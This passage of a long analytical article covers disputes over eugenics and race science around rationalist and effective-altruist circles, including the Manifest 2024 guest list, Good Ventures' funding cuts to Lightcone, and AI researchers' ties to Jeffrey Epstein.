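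Torres wrote about Yudkowsky again that October, after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing against building superintelligence. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres wrote that the two men "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct" and had been careful to hide their worldview. Yudkowsky's willingness to make the trade in a hypothetical case does not show that he is indifferent to real people's deaths. The accusation of concealment is also odd, because Torres had quoted the view from Yudkowsky's public remarks three months earlier.

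Digital eugenics has less to do with racism than the name suggests, because a plan to replace everyone does not rank human races. The abstract of Gebru's talk *#TeamHuman*, at the UC Davis School of Law, describes AGI's originators as wanting to replace humans with "a superior race", but "race" there means a new kind of being. Gebru and Torres could reply that digital eugenics and racial ranking both involve judging beings by intelligence. The similarity is real, but it does not show that someone who wants intelligent machines to succeed us thinks less of Black people.

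No peer-reviewed work appears to reply to the First Monday paper by name. The nearest is *The penalty of Adams*, a review essay by the astronomer Milan Ćirković that the Journal of Posthuman Studies accepted in March 2026. Ćirković (2026) mainly answers Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* and Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, which makes a related criticism of Silicon Valley. He calls Becker's tone conspiratorial and says that most transhumanists consider the extinction of present-day humans neither necessary nor desirable.

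Ćirković argues from biology that posthumans need not replace humans, since bacteria did not die out when more complex cells evolved, and birds prospered alongside mammals. These examples show that coexistence is possible but not that it is likely, and Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. Ćirković also quotes with approval Robin Hanson's claim that future AIs will be our descendants and that fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake, which is unlikely to reassure readers who share Torres's fears.

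Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI impossible while demanding rules to prevent it. That objection doesn't work against Gebru and Torres, who doubt that AGI is a coherent goal but oppose attempts to build it, because such attempts can cause harm even if they never succeed. The harms that Gebru and Torres describe come from systems that already exist.

### What an idea's origins can show

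*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think the TESCREAL ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on alignment, the effort to give AI the right goals. The origins of these ideas do not make the work illegitimate. Scientists rejected Galton's eugenics but kept the statistical concept of correlation, which he also developed. Likewise, whether powerful AI is likely to escape human control does not depend on who first warned of it.

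The EA Forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* uses the critics' own method against them, tracing their language about millenarianism to theological and political arguments of the early and mid twentieth century. Even if this history is correct, it does not refute Gebru and Torres, just as their history of transhumanism cannot refute Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's arguments about AI.

A movement's origins can help explain what its members do now if something still connects the past to the present. Some longtermists accept part of the critique. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, an EA Forum post, calls it "indisputable" that efforts to avoid existential risks can be tied to racist or eugenic precedents, and says parts of the recent attacks have merit.

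The claim that these ideologies influenced the founding of AI companies is well supported. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk backed DeepMind or OpenAI when AGI was still a marginal goal, and the people around them had been discussing superintelligence for years. Gebru and Torres are less convincing when they make the ideologies a central reason for the whole race to build AGI. Researchers proposed machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities" in 1955, more than thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months by the time Microsoft reportedly increased its investment in OpenAI to $10 billion in 2023, so investors had a commercial reason to fund AI whether or not they believed in a posthuman future.

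The paper's claim about concepts is also partly right. PELTIV and "dysgenic pressures" show that some influential people continued to rank human beings by intelligence or to worry about the heredity of whole populations. Critics can object to this without proving that anyone hated another race, and an organisation can stop doing it and still work on AI safety.

If racist and sexist statements are symptoms of the ideology, as the critique claims, transhumanists and longtermists should make them more often than other engineers and philosophers of the same age, sex and background. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, and a collection of offensive quotations from only one side can't replace it. At least some of the sexism in AI has other causes, because women at MIT's AI laboratory were documenting harassment in the early 1980s, before any organised Extropian group existed.

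## Conference speakers and funders' decisions, 2024 to 2026

Robin Hanson, who lost a speaking engagement in Munich in 2020, was one of 57 featured guests at Manifest, a festival about prediction markets held in Berkeley, California, in June 2024. Critics objected to several other guests because of what they had written about race or eugenics, including Richard Hanania, who had once published white-nationalist articles under a false name. The organisers stood by every invitation. Meanwhile, effective altruism's largest donor was deciding which causes and communities to stop funding.

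On a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The idea has long appealed to rationalists, and Hanson helped to develop it. About 600 people came to Manifest 2024 at Lighthaven, a former hotel run by Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone, a rationalist organisation headed by Oliver Habryka, also runs LessWrong.

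### The Guardian's article and its errors

On 16 June, a week after the festival, The Guardian's American edition published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had collapsed in 2022, and the managers of its bankruptcy were suing Lightcone and related organisations to recover donations. Wilson and Winston described the lawsuit and listed Manifest guests whom they linked to racism, sexism or eugenics.

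Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024) lists several mistakes in The Guardian's article. The journalists called Manifund a prediction market, but it is a grant programme. Habryka said they had also misidentified the registered agent and the sole member of the company that owns Lighthaven. They wrote that he had not answered a request for comment, but he said he never received one. According to Quillette, The Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections.

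Habryka also denied that FTX money had helped to buy Lighthaven. The lawsuit alleged that FTX's foundation had wired $1 million towards the deposit as a loan, which nobody had repaid. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a late-2024 appeal for donations, Habryka wrote that FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively but had never given it money directly for Lighthaven. By then Lightcone had settled the case and returned about half of what FTX had given it. The Guardian was entitled to report the allegation, but it didn't mention that Habryka had evidence against it until well into the article.

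None of this affected what the article reported about the guests. Their defenders mostly disputed what the facts meant.

| Guest | What The Guardian reported | What defenders replied |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Anomaly, philosopher | He published "Defending Eugenics" in 2018, calling for a "non-coercive" kind | He means choices such as screening embryos (Quillette) |
| Razib Khan, writer on genetics | The New York Times dropped him a day after hiring him, when Gawker reported that he had written for two far-right outlets | The journalists attacked where he had published, not what he had written (Quillette) |
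| Stephen Hsu, physicist | He resigned as a vice-president of Michigan State University in 2020 after protesters accused him of promoting scientific racism | He is a curious academic whose interests get him into trouble (a member of Lightcone's team) |
| Brian Chau, campaigner for faster AI development | He had called the United States a "Black supremacist" country | His critics exaggerated a minor error about George Floyd's criminal record (Quillette) |
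| Richard Hanania, political scientist | He wrote white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym | He has apologised and changed his views (Quillette) |

The defence of Anomaly relies on the distinction between coercion and parents' choices, and is fair on that point. The defence of Chau is weaker because it leaves out his remark about Black supremacy. One EA Forum user complained that nearly everyone on Twitter was discussing the journalists' mistakes rather than the guest list.

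### What an attendee heard

While The Guardian's article was circulating, a Manifest attendee published a pseudonymous account on the EA Forum. The attendee had also been to two other events at Lighthaven in the preceding days, including LessOnline, a gathering for bloggers and their readers. They found people extremely friendly and had more interesting conversations than they could count. But they put eight of the guests at Manifest and LessOnline in the "eugenics/HBD" camp, and thought these guests had attracted ticket holders who came mainly for those subjects.

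According to the attendee, these people tested strangers by mentioning an interest in "demographics", or using a crude word, and waiting for a reaction. Anyone who did not get visibly angry could join in. Curtis Yarvin, the best-known neoreactionary writer, did not attend Manifest but invited its participants to a party at his house. The attendee thought the talk about race there was only slightly worse than what they had heard after midnight at the festival, but that the guests were more hostile to transgender people.

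The account gives few examples of what anyone said, because the attendee feared that details would reveal who they were. A member of Lightcone's team objected that the post used "racist" both as a grave accusation and as a description of beliefs about genetics, without showing that anyone deserved the accusation. The attendee conceded that they had listed few specific incidents and suggested that the organisers survey participants anonymously. A survey would have provided much better evidence than either person's impression.

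One forum user guessed that more than 10 per cent of the people at Manifest were curious about human biodiversity. If the figure was exactly 10 per cent, someone who talked to 20 random attendees had about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of meeting at least one such person. At 5 per cent, the chance was still 64 per cent. So most people there could have noticed even a small minority. But attendees choose whom to talk to, and someone who went only to sessions on forecasting might have met none of them. That would explain why some participants came home appalled while others had noticed nothing.

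### Why the organisers invited them

Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market company Manifold, had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, and asked critics to blame him rather than his fellow organisers or Lighthaven. He had looked for notable people with something interesting to share whom attendees would enjoy hearing. He cared more about what speakers could add than about any embarrassing past. He found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful, but thought his essays showed that he was more than a provocateur.

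Another reason Chen gave was that betting requires people to disagree, so he expected a festival about prediction markets to attract disagreeable people. He also wanted opponents to meet in person. Chau, for example, debated Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development.

Manifest's representative told The Guardian that Hanania had used prediction markets extensively, that Chau was there for the debate on AI, and that the organisers had not invited anyone to speak about race and IQ. The festival had "no specific views on eugenics or race & IQ". This explains those two invitations, but not why so many of the guests were known for the same few controversies, which some forum users refused to believe was a coincidence. Chen's criteria may be the reason. Organisers who choose people for being popular and interesting to their audience, without asking what made them popular, will choose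 several with the same kind of notoriety whenever part of the audience enjoys it.

A couple of months before the festival, the organisers discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. Chen worried about "evaporative cooling", in which a group's more reasonable members leave because of the extreme ones, making the group still more extreme. He therefore looked for additional guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", though he later thought he could have gone further. The festival also had security guards, two people participants could complain to, and a short list of people barred for past misconduct.

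Habryka defended Lightcone as a landlord, saying it would rent Lighthaven to almost anyone who paid enough. He said it might even host staff retreats for AI companies, though there was hardly any group whose actions he condemned more. A commercial hotel could make the same defense, but Lightcone also asks for donations on the grounds that Lighthaven helps humanity's future go well. If it takes credit for its best events, it can't easily disclaim responsibility for the others. Some donors said they regretted giving after they learned that Lightcone might rent to AI companies.

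### Hanania's past and his later writing

Hanania, who had run the experiment on whether public figures should apologise, was the guest forum users argued about most. In August 2023, HuffPost reported that he had written for white-supremacist websites around 2010 under the name Richard Hoste. According to HuffPost, he had supported the forced sterilisation of people with low IQs and opposed interracial relationships. Hanania admitted writing the articles and said he now found many of his old beliefs repulsive.

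Hanania's defenders point to what he has published since. Quillette describes his current views as close to mainstream liberalism and notes that he spends much of his time mocking the populist right. A writer who had appeared on his podcast credited him with challenging a mostly right-leaning audience. Hanania had praised the writer's defence of surrogacy, had written against factory farming, and had discussed with the writer on the podcast why liberalism needs a spirited defence. The writer argued that Hanania might seem from the left to be making far-right ideas respectable, but that the far right accuses him of doing the same for abortion and open borders.

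Critics point to two of Hanania's tweets from 2023. In one, he wrote that America needed "more policing, incarceration, and surveillance of black people". In the other, he called "these people" animals after police arrested Daniel Penny, a white man, over the death of Jordan Neely, a Black man, on the New York subway. (A jury later acquitted Penny.) Many readers thought that by "these people" Hanania meant Black people. When a forum user asked him, he said he had meant criminals and those who excuse them, that he knew how it looked, and that he had written it without thinking.

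Hanania's critics and defenders both made mistakes about him. A professional forecaster wrote that Hanania considered gender-neutral pronouns worse than genocide. In the essay, Hanania had called it "deranged" that pronouns made him angrier than genocide did, and the forecaster apologised for misreading it. One defender said that every accusation of racism they had checked was false or out of context. But Hanania's tweet about policing explicitly singles out Black people, and his explanation of the other tweet does not cover it.

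Hanania had given up white nationalism long before HuffPost exposed him, which is better evidence of a real change than an apology. But the tweets show that, more than ten years after the articles he disowned, he could still write about Black people as a group to be controlled. He posted them a few months before his public renunciation, so they do not show that he went back on it. His critics could cite what he had written the year before the festival, while Bostrom's had to rely on one email he wrote as a student.

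One forum user had seen less overt racism from Hanania over the past year, and had heard that his views on transgender people softened slightly after he met some at the first Manifest in 2023. The user wanted "a way back" for him but did not yet want him as a celebrated speaker, and suggested that he write an article saying he had changed his mind about the pronouns essay and the tweet on Neely's death. This was practical because Hanania could have written the article without giving up any other opinion, and organisers could have checked whether he had done so.

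### Who stays away

The forecaster who had misread Hanania's essay built forecasting tools and ran an AI think tank, so he was the kind of person Manifest wanted. He stayed away because of the "edgy" guests, and did not want to come just to balance them out. The writer who had been on Hanania's podcast replied that he would have liked both men to attend. But if the forecaster would come only without Hanania, the writer preferred that the forecaster stay home rather than use his reputation to deprive others of the chance to meet Hanania.

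One of the organisers thought the forecaster had confused the event's atmosphere with its choice of guests. The "fun" they were proud of meant karaoke, wrestling and s'mores, and had nothing to do with slurs or provocation. They could have invited Hanania to a serious conference in an ordinary hotel, or held a festival with only gentle guests. The two choices were indeed separate, so the organisers could have kept everything they valued about the atmosphere without inviting the most divisive guests.

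People also disagreed about what a speaker's worst opinions reveal. Chen cited Scott Alexander's essay "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out", which argues for judging thinkers by their best ideas, because one brilliant idea can be worth many bad ones. A critic replied that if someone reasons badly about race, listeners should trust their reasoning less on other subjects too. Alexander's rule works better when listeners can test an idea for themselves, such as a proposal for a new kind of market, than when they have to rely on the speaker's judgement, as they often do at a talk on politics.

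Participants gave Manifest an average of 9.0 out of 10 when the organisers asked whether they would recommend it to a friend. Like the NIPS poll, the survey did not include people who had stayed away.

Some readers left LessWrong as well. In *[Linkpost] Guardian article covering Lightcone Infrastructure*, a reader accused rationalists of dwelling on the journalists' bad faith and asked whether anything would make them examine their own community. Another user was sad that readers had voted this comment down to zero. Others preferred to avoid the subject because they could not recall an online discussion of it that had gone well. The first reader then said they were done with the site and advised people of colour to "RUN!"

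The philosopher David Thorstad took the argument further in a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He treats human biodiversity as the latest version of race science and traces its influence on effective altruism and neighbouring communities. His examples include Manifest, Hanania, Alexander's blog and LessWrong. He thinks that even debating the claims of human biodiversity does harm.

The best reply to Thorstad comes from people who reject the claims of human biodiversity but still want to argue about them. One forum user thought much of it was "bunk" and said he would happily discuss it with anyone, as he would almost any subject. If everyone who disagrees refuses to talk, believers hear only from each other. This is a good reason to publish rebuttals, as Alexander did with neoreaction, since readers can choose whether to read them. It is a weaker reason to tolerate the subject at a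 forecasting festival, where a Black participant may have to defend their intelligence to a stranger.

The attendee who wrote about Manifest wanted effective altruism to keep more distance from the rationalists. An effective altruist in New York reported that the two groups were already more separate there, and believed this had made the local EA group more welcoming than those in the San Francisco area. This was one person's impression, and the two places also differ in many other ways.

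### LessOnline and a summit on reproduction

LessOnline and Manifest, both held at Lighthaven, chose their guests differently. A LessOnline organiser said they had chosen guests from a list of blogs they admired and would have removed a blogger for actual racism. The organiser said Manifest invited popular people "with less regards for why they are popular", a policy that had advantages but produced a very different set of speakers. Both events sold tickets to the public, so LessOnline's rule gave its organisers no control over the audience.

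Both events returned to Lighthaven in 2025. In 2026 the campus also hosted a conference on genetic enhancement and related technologies. *Attend the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 16–18, Berkeley* advertises talks on predicting traits from embryos' genes, editing those genes, making eggs and sperm from other cells, artificial wombs, ethics and regulation. Opponents of voluntary eugenics will object to much of that programme, but nobody who buys a ticket will be surprised by its subject, whereas people went to Manifest to hear about forecasting. Even the attendee who complained about Manifest objected only to speakers who would attract the wrong crowd, not to research on having healthier and smarter children.

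Critics have since used this history to question rationalists' authority on AI. In September 2026, a week after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of extinction, Duncan (2026) argued in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that the community's record of "race science" and affection for autocracy matters because its alumni now ask the public to trust them. That record is a reason to check their judgement, though many people unconnected to Lighthaven make the same arguments about AI.

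### The causes that Good Ventures left

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommends grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to pay for them.

In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which accounted for less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It said that working in so many fields had stretched its leaders too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on work they felt "more bought in" on and had time to engage with. It did not mention reputation in the announcement. It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

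It also does not list the sub-causes. In the EA Forum discussion under *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, one commenter listed the ones they knew about: wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and "digital minds", meaning research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Lightcone's appeal also lists "rationality community building". Most of these have nothing to do with race, so the withdrawal as a whole was not a response to racist statements, even if such statements influenced part of it.

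People also disagreed about whether the new limits were partly political. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a commenter complained that someone senior had simply answered "This is false" to a claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund anyone even close to the right of centre. The commenter thought it fairer to say that the funder had become much more hesitant about right-leaning groups but might still support some. An October 2025 update that Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy work lends this some support.

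### How far reputation was the reason

Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in the forum discussion than Good Ventures had in its announcement. Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to avoid anything that harmed their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that might damage it further. Moskovitz called this "basically right" and added that such projects also harmed the whole movement. He later withdrew the reply because he thought everyone had misunderstood it.

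He objected to the idea that "PR risk" explained everything. He wrote that every cause also took energy, attention and political influence, and that he had less of those than of money. He gave the example of insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to leave it to a donor who felt strongly about it. He said the causes he dropped combined low conviction with the "highest pain potential".

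Moskovitz did not think he could escape responsibility by letting others choose the grants. When one person suggested giving a large endowment to an independent organisation, he replied that he had once proposed this himself, but colleagues had told him it was naive to expect critics to accept it. He wrote that people in San Francisco still reviled him for supposedly supporting the former district attorney Chesa Boudin. He had not voted for Boudin, and his only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin.

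Moskovitz wrote that rationalists' openness had become "a kind of purity test", in which they welcomed people with very fringe opinions as long as they had one unusual view that was correct. He said he was tired of learning that someone he loathed had received a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". A forum user asked whether he meant Hanania, and argued that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an EA one. Moskovitz named nobody in his answer. He said that rationalists, even in spaces where they were guests, were the ones who made room for such people, by insisting on judging each idea separately from the person's other views.

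This was a matter of conscience as well as reputation, since someone who despises a speaker might refuse to fund an event even if no journalist would ever find out. Moskovitz's remarks also make it hard to accept that he stopped funding the rationalists mainly for lack of time, because letting Open Philanthropy's staff keep recommending grants to them would have taken him no time. He said he no longer trusted their judgement enough.

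Habryka called the policy a blacklist of particular methods and associations. He thought it would lead people to avoid any conclusion that might embarrass a donor, and that this was especially dangerous in AI research, where nobody yet knows which strange questions will matter. He also argued that other large donors, such as Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, had come to AI safety through the same odd ideas that Good Ventures was dropping. Moskovitz found that implausible, and believed the movement's eccentricity had put off many more donors than it attracted.

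The case of digital minds supports Habryka's argument. The cause lost its main funder partly because Moskovitz worried that the topic would make people associate AI safety with conscious killer robots. In the October 2025 update, Good Ventures said it was again open to supporting such work. But donors are not obliged to fund a community whose norms they reject. Moskovitz said he wanted other people to fund what he was leaving, and acknowledged that his decisions had made Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees more cautious than he had intended.

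### What Lightcone lost

Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from Lightcone before Manifest 2024. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years: $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. In a podcast, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka said Moskovitz grew more concerned about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024. The festival cannot have caused the first cut, though it may have hardened Moskovitz's view.

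Good Ventures then ruled out any further grants to Lightcone. According to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Good Ventures would not fund organisations that did almost any rationality community building, even as a small part of their work. Habryka wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong worth funding. He cited Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, in which LessWrong cost $46 per point of estimated impact, compared with $88 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

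Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, only partly because of Good Ventures. FTX's charitable fund, another of Lightcone's three largest funders, had disappeared in the bankruptcy, and the lawsuit took most of Habryka's energy for a year. The third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, continued to give. But its main donor, Tallinn, had helped pay for the FTX settlement, and in return he planned to withhold half of any future grants to Lightcone until he had recovered $1.29 million. Habryka roughly estimated that Lightcone could count on about a sixth of its former funding.

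Individuals made up some of the difference. Buterin and McCaleb each gave $1 million in 2023, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lighthaven also earned more from events than Habryka had expected, about $3.2 million in 2025 against costs of $3.6 million. Customers like Manifest therefore became more important to Lightcone as its largest donors left, which gave it a financial reason to be tolerant about whom it rented to.

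Open Philanthropy also looked for other donors. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, described a "major change" in Open Philanthropy's direction as Good Ventures approached its founders' preferred rate of spending. Having more donors would make it harder for any one of them to close off a whole field, but also harder to keep money from a project that most of the others found repugnant.

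In late 2025 Habryka wrote that Lightcone Infrastructure would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations. In its October 2025 update, Good Ventures said it was again open to funding work on digital minds and some research on the long-term future, but it did not mention rationality community building.

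## The Epstein emails and AI researchers, 2025 and 2026

Several researchers who dealt with the financier Jeffrey Epstein now say they gave too little thought to whose money to accept. Epstein pleaded guilty to two sex charges in Florida in 2008, one of them involving a minor, and served about 13 months in jail. Federal agents arrested him for sex trafficking in 2019, and he died in jail while awaiting trial.

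Epstein cultivated scientists for two decades. Scientific American cites an estimate that he gave researchers a few tens of millions of dollars at most. He said in 2017 that he favoured "rebel" scientists. The historian Naomi Oreskes has linked his interest in the genetics of behaviour to eugenics, and The New York Times reported in 2019 that he had told scientists he hoped to seed the human race with his own DNA. Some of his money went to AI and transhumanist groups when few other donors were interested in them.

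### How the emails became public

In November 2025, the US House Oversight Committee released a large set of documents from Epstein's estate. The Justice Department released about 3 million more pages in late January 2026. Unlike subscribers to the Extropians list, who knew that their messages would be kept in a public archive, people who wrote to Epstein had no warning that their messages would become public.

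Appearing in these files does not show that someone did anything wrong. They contain thousands of names, but only one other person, Epstein's confidant Ghislaine Maxwell, was convicted in the case, according to the South China Morning Post. *After Epstein* (2026), an article in AI researcher Ben Goertzel's local newspaper, The Beachcomber, reports that his name came up 802 times in the Justice Department's searchable archive. A count like this mainly measures how much two people wrote to each other. Mycroft, in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million*, reported no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

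### Joscha Bach's emails about race, sex and fascism

Joscha Bach is a German cognitive scientist who works on AI and machine consciousness. In July 2016 he and Epstein exchanged emails in which Bach wrote about race, sex and fascism. The Boston Globe reported on the exchange soon after the House committee released it.

Bach wrote on his Substack that Epstein distrusted peer review and preferred to test his theories on the best minds he could find. Epstein often sent him short emails of random thoughts, and Bach said he had tried to "probe and understand" a worldview darker and more radical than that of anyone else he knew. He also said that his view on race had changed since 2016.

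This explains why Bach discussed such subjects with Epstein, but only partly explains what he wrote. If his view on race has changed, he was probably expressing his own opinion in 2016, not just drawing out Epstein's. Still, Bach went further than Nick Bostrom by saying that he had changed his mind, since Bostrom never said directly whether he still believed his 1996 claim.

Byline Times (2025) praised the Globe's reporting but criticised it for treating Bach's comments in isolation. Byline Times argued that such ideas had moved through longtermist organisations, institutions Epstein funded, and AI networks that now influence Silicon Valley's politics. As with the TESCREAL critique, shared funders and correspondents are good evidence of contact, but showing that an idea spread this way would also require evidence that people adopted it because of that contact.

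The most detailed objections concern what Bach knew about Epstein. Giridharadas writes in *Epstein's mind concierge* that Epstein's support for Bach began in 2013, when MIT's Media Lab offered Bach a fellowship at $60,000 a year. Bach told Epstein that his family of four needed $100,000, and Epstein replied, "no problem." Epstein then gave MIT $300,000 to support Bach's research. A law firm that later investigated for MIT concluded that the lab had hired Bach largely because Epstein subsidised the cost.

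Bach later sent Epstein's office details of the flights he wanted, his children's school bills and rent bills of $6,500 a month. Briefly's *San Francisco AI exec had kids' Menlo Park tuition paid for* reports that he accepted tens of thousands of dollars from Epstein. Bach therefore stood to lose money if he offended him. In one email, Epstein asked Bach for a frank opinion of him and promised not to cut his funding over the answer.

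Bach's July 2017 reply is the main evidence against his later account. He wrote that the first sentence of Epstein's Wikipedia entry called Epstein a sex offender, and that outsiders knew almost nothing else about him. He blamed America's difficulty with "all things sex related" for making Epstein a pariah. He said Epstein could not regain his social standing while presenting himself as an "unrepentant and unevolving connoisseur of immature girls". He also said the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram had refused to meet Epstein because of the company he kept.

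In his public statement, however, Bach wrote that people he trusted had assured him Epstein had reformed. He said he had never met an academic in Epstein's network who knew of Epstein breaking the law after his conviction. Giridharadas finds the two accounts hard to reconcile. They don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2017 email describes Epstein's image and attitudes and mentions no new crime. But the email shows that Bach knew about the conviction and doubted that Epstein appeared repentant, and he still ended by thanking Epstein for his "unwavering support".

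Bach also wrote to Epstein in February 2019, a few months after the Miami Herald exposed how leniently prosecutors had treated Epstein. He hoped the "current turmoils" were not worrying Epstein, and mentioned that his own funds were running low. When Giridharadas asked for an interview, Bach said he was generally not interested in "partisan culture war topics" but invited written questions. He had not answered them when Giridharadas published the essay.

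Liquid AI, a company that had worked with Bach, ended the relationship. His present employer, the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, kept him, and he was its executive director in February 2026. Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness* lists him as a board director who leads the institute's vision and direction. The institute does not appear to have commented publicly on the emails.

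### Larry Summers and the OpenAI board

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was known for a remark about women long before his emails became public. In January 2005, as president of Harvard, he suggested at an economics conference that "innate" differences between the sexes might help explain why elite universities had so few female scientists. The MIT biologist Nancy Hopkins walked out and later told the student newspaper that she felt physically ill. Hemel's *Summers Draws Fire For Remarks on Women* also quoted two Harvard professors who had heard the speech and thought the press was taking it out of context.

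Summers apologised within days. In his *Letter from President Summers on women and science*, he regretted the effect of his comments and not having weighed them more carefully. He denied saying or believing that girls are less able than boys. He left the presidency in 2006. Al Jazeera's *Ex-Harvard president Larry Summers apologises over Epstein emails* (2025) says the remarks forced him out, but he had also been in other disputes at Harvard, several of which McGrane (2025) reviews in *From Cornel West to Remarks About Women in Science*.

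OpenAI appointed Larry Summers to its board in November 2023, just after reinstating Sam Altman as chief executive. Rachel Metz (2025), in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*, writes that his connections on Wall Street and in Washington won him the nomination. He then helped review Altman's firing. His remarks about women were famous and almost 19 years old, so OpenAI presumably either thought they no longer mattered or valued his connections more.

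The House release showed that Summers had kept writing to Epstein for years after the 2008 conviction. On 17 November 2025, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" and would step back from public commitments. He resigned from OpenAI's board two days later, a week after the emails came out. OpenAI said in a statement that it respected his decision and appreciated his contributions. The statement did not mention Epstein or women in science.

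An October 2017 email from Summers to Epstein linked the two controversies. Summers wrote that he had "yipped about inclusion" at an event, where he said that women had half the world's IQ but did not mention that they were more than 51 per cent of the population. Taken literally, if women are 51 per cent of the population and have half the total IQ, their average IQ would be about 4 per cent lower than men's.

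In *Noted economist likes to talk about demographics* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman mocked the population figure. Women are slightly less than half of the world's people. Al Jazeera took the email as a sign that Summers still held his earlier beliefs. A private joke is weak evidence of a considered opinion, and he may partly have been mocking his own reputation. But the joke undermines his 2005 letter, because it depends on the idea he had denied believing.

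The old remarks therefore explain some of the coverage of his resignation but probably not the resignation itself. They had not kept him off the board in 2023. Summers said that leaving OpenAI was in line with his earlier announcement, in which he took responsibility for continuing to communicate with Epstein. He did not cite his remarks about women as a reason.

Harvard took longer to act, opening a new review of its connections to Epstein on 19 November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), an earlier review had found more than $9 million in gifts from him between 1998 and 2008 and none after his conviction. Summers had still kept up his friendship with Epstein. On 25 February 2026, the university announced that Summers would give up his professorship at the end of the academic year. WBUR (2026) reported that a spokesman connected this with the review of the released documents.

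### What Ben Goertzel says he received

Ben Goertzel apologised in early 2026 for taking Epstein's money. In an essay on his Substack, *Goertzel vs Epstein*, he estimated that Epstein had given his projects about $360,000 over some 17 years, including about $100,000 after Epstein's sentencing in 2008.

His own list gives the opposite result.

| Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $100,000 | A one-year research fellowship at the University of New Mexico |
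| 2009 | $62,000 | A videographer ($2,000), sponsorship of a conference ($10,000) and six months' work on a book (about $50,000) |
| 2011 | $10,000 | AGI research, through the transhumanist group Humanity+ |
| 2013 | $50,000 | A donation through Humanity+ ($30,000) and matching funds for a Hong Kong government grant ($20,000) |
| 2014 | $70,000 | Matching funds for a second grant ($45,000) and an AI laboratory in Ethiopia ($25,000) |
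| 2015 | $65,000 | More matching funds ($35,000) and analysis of medical data for longevity research ($30,000) |
| 2016 | $3,000 | Drinks and snacks at a conference |

The items from 2009 onwards add up to $260,000, or 72 per cent of the total. Only the New Mexico fellowship came before the sentencing. Goertzel may have swapped the two periods, since $100,000 is the correct figure for the earlier one and the whole list adds up to $360,000. He published the list himself, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide the later gifts. But the error matters because most of the money came after the conviction, and he presents his failure to look into that conviction as his main mistake.

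The money for the videographer went to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which by 2016 had been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its staff say the institute discussed a $300,000 donation with Epstein that year, looked into him and turned the money down. The sum was large enough to prompt an inquiry, whereas most of Goertzel's requests were small.

Goertzel wrote that, without doing any research, he believed Epstein's claim that political enemies had framed Epstein for soliciting prostitution. Goertzel was going through a divorce at the time, and the financial crisis was ruining his business. He was also reassured that famous scientists such as Marvin Minsky and Noam Chomsky still accepted Epstein. If they were also relying on other people's judgement, many distinguished people could take Epstein's money without anyone checking his background.

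Goertzel told The Beachcomber that in 2008 people could have learned about the plea deal only by searching local newspapers. The Beachcomber found coverage that year by outlets including CBS News, NBC News, The Guardian and The New York Times. The Times had described a police account of a 14-year-old girl who said she was paid for massages. Goertzel did not remember reading any of it. More plausibly, he said that the full scale of the abuse was not yet public. The authorities' leniency may also have made Epstein's story easier to believe. PBS News' *4 key findings in the Jeffrey Epstein report* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the House committee blamed "repeated failures" by law enforcement and prosecutors for crimes Epstein committed after 2005.

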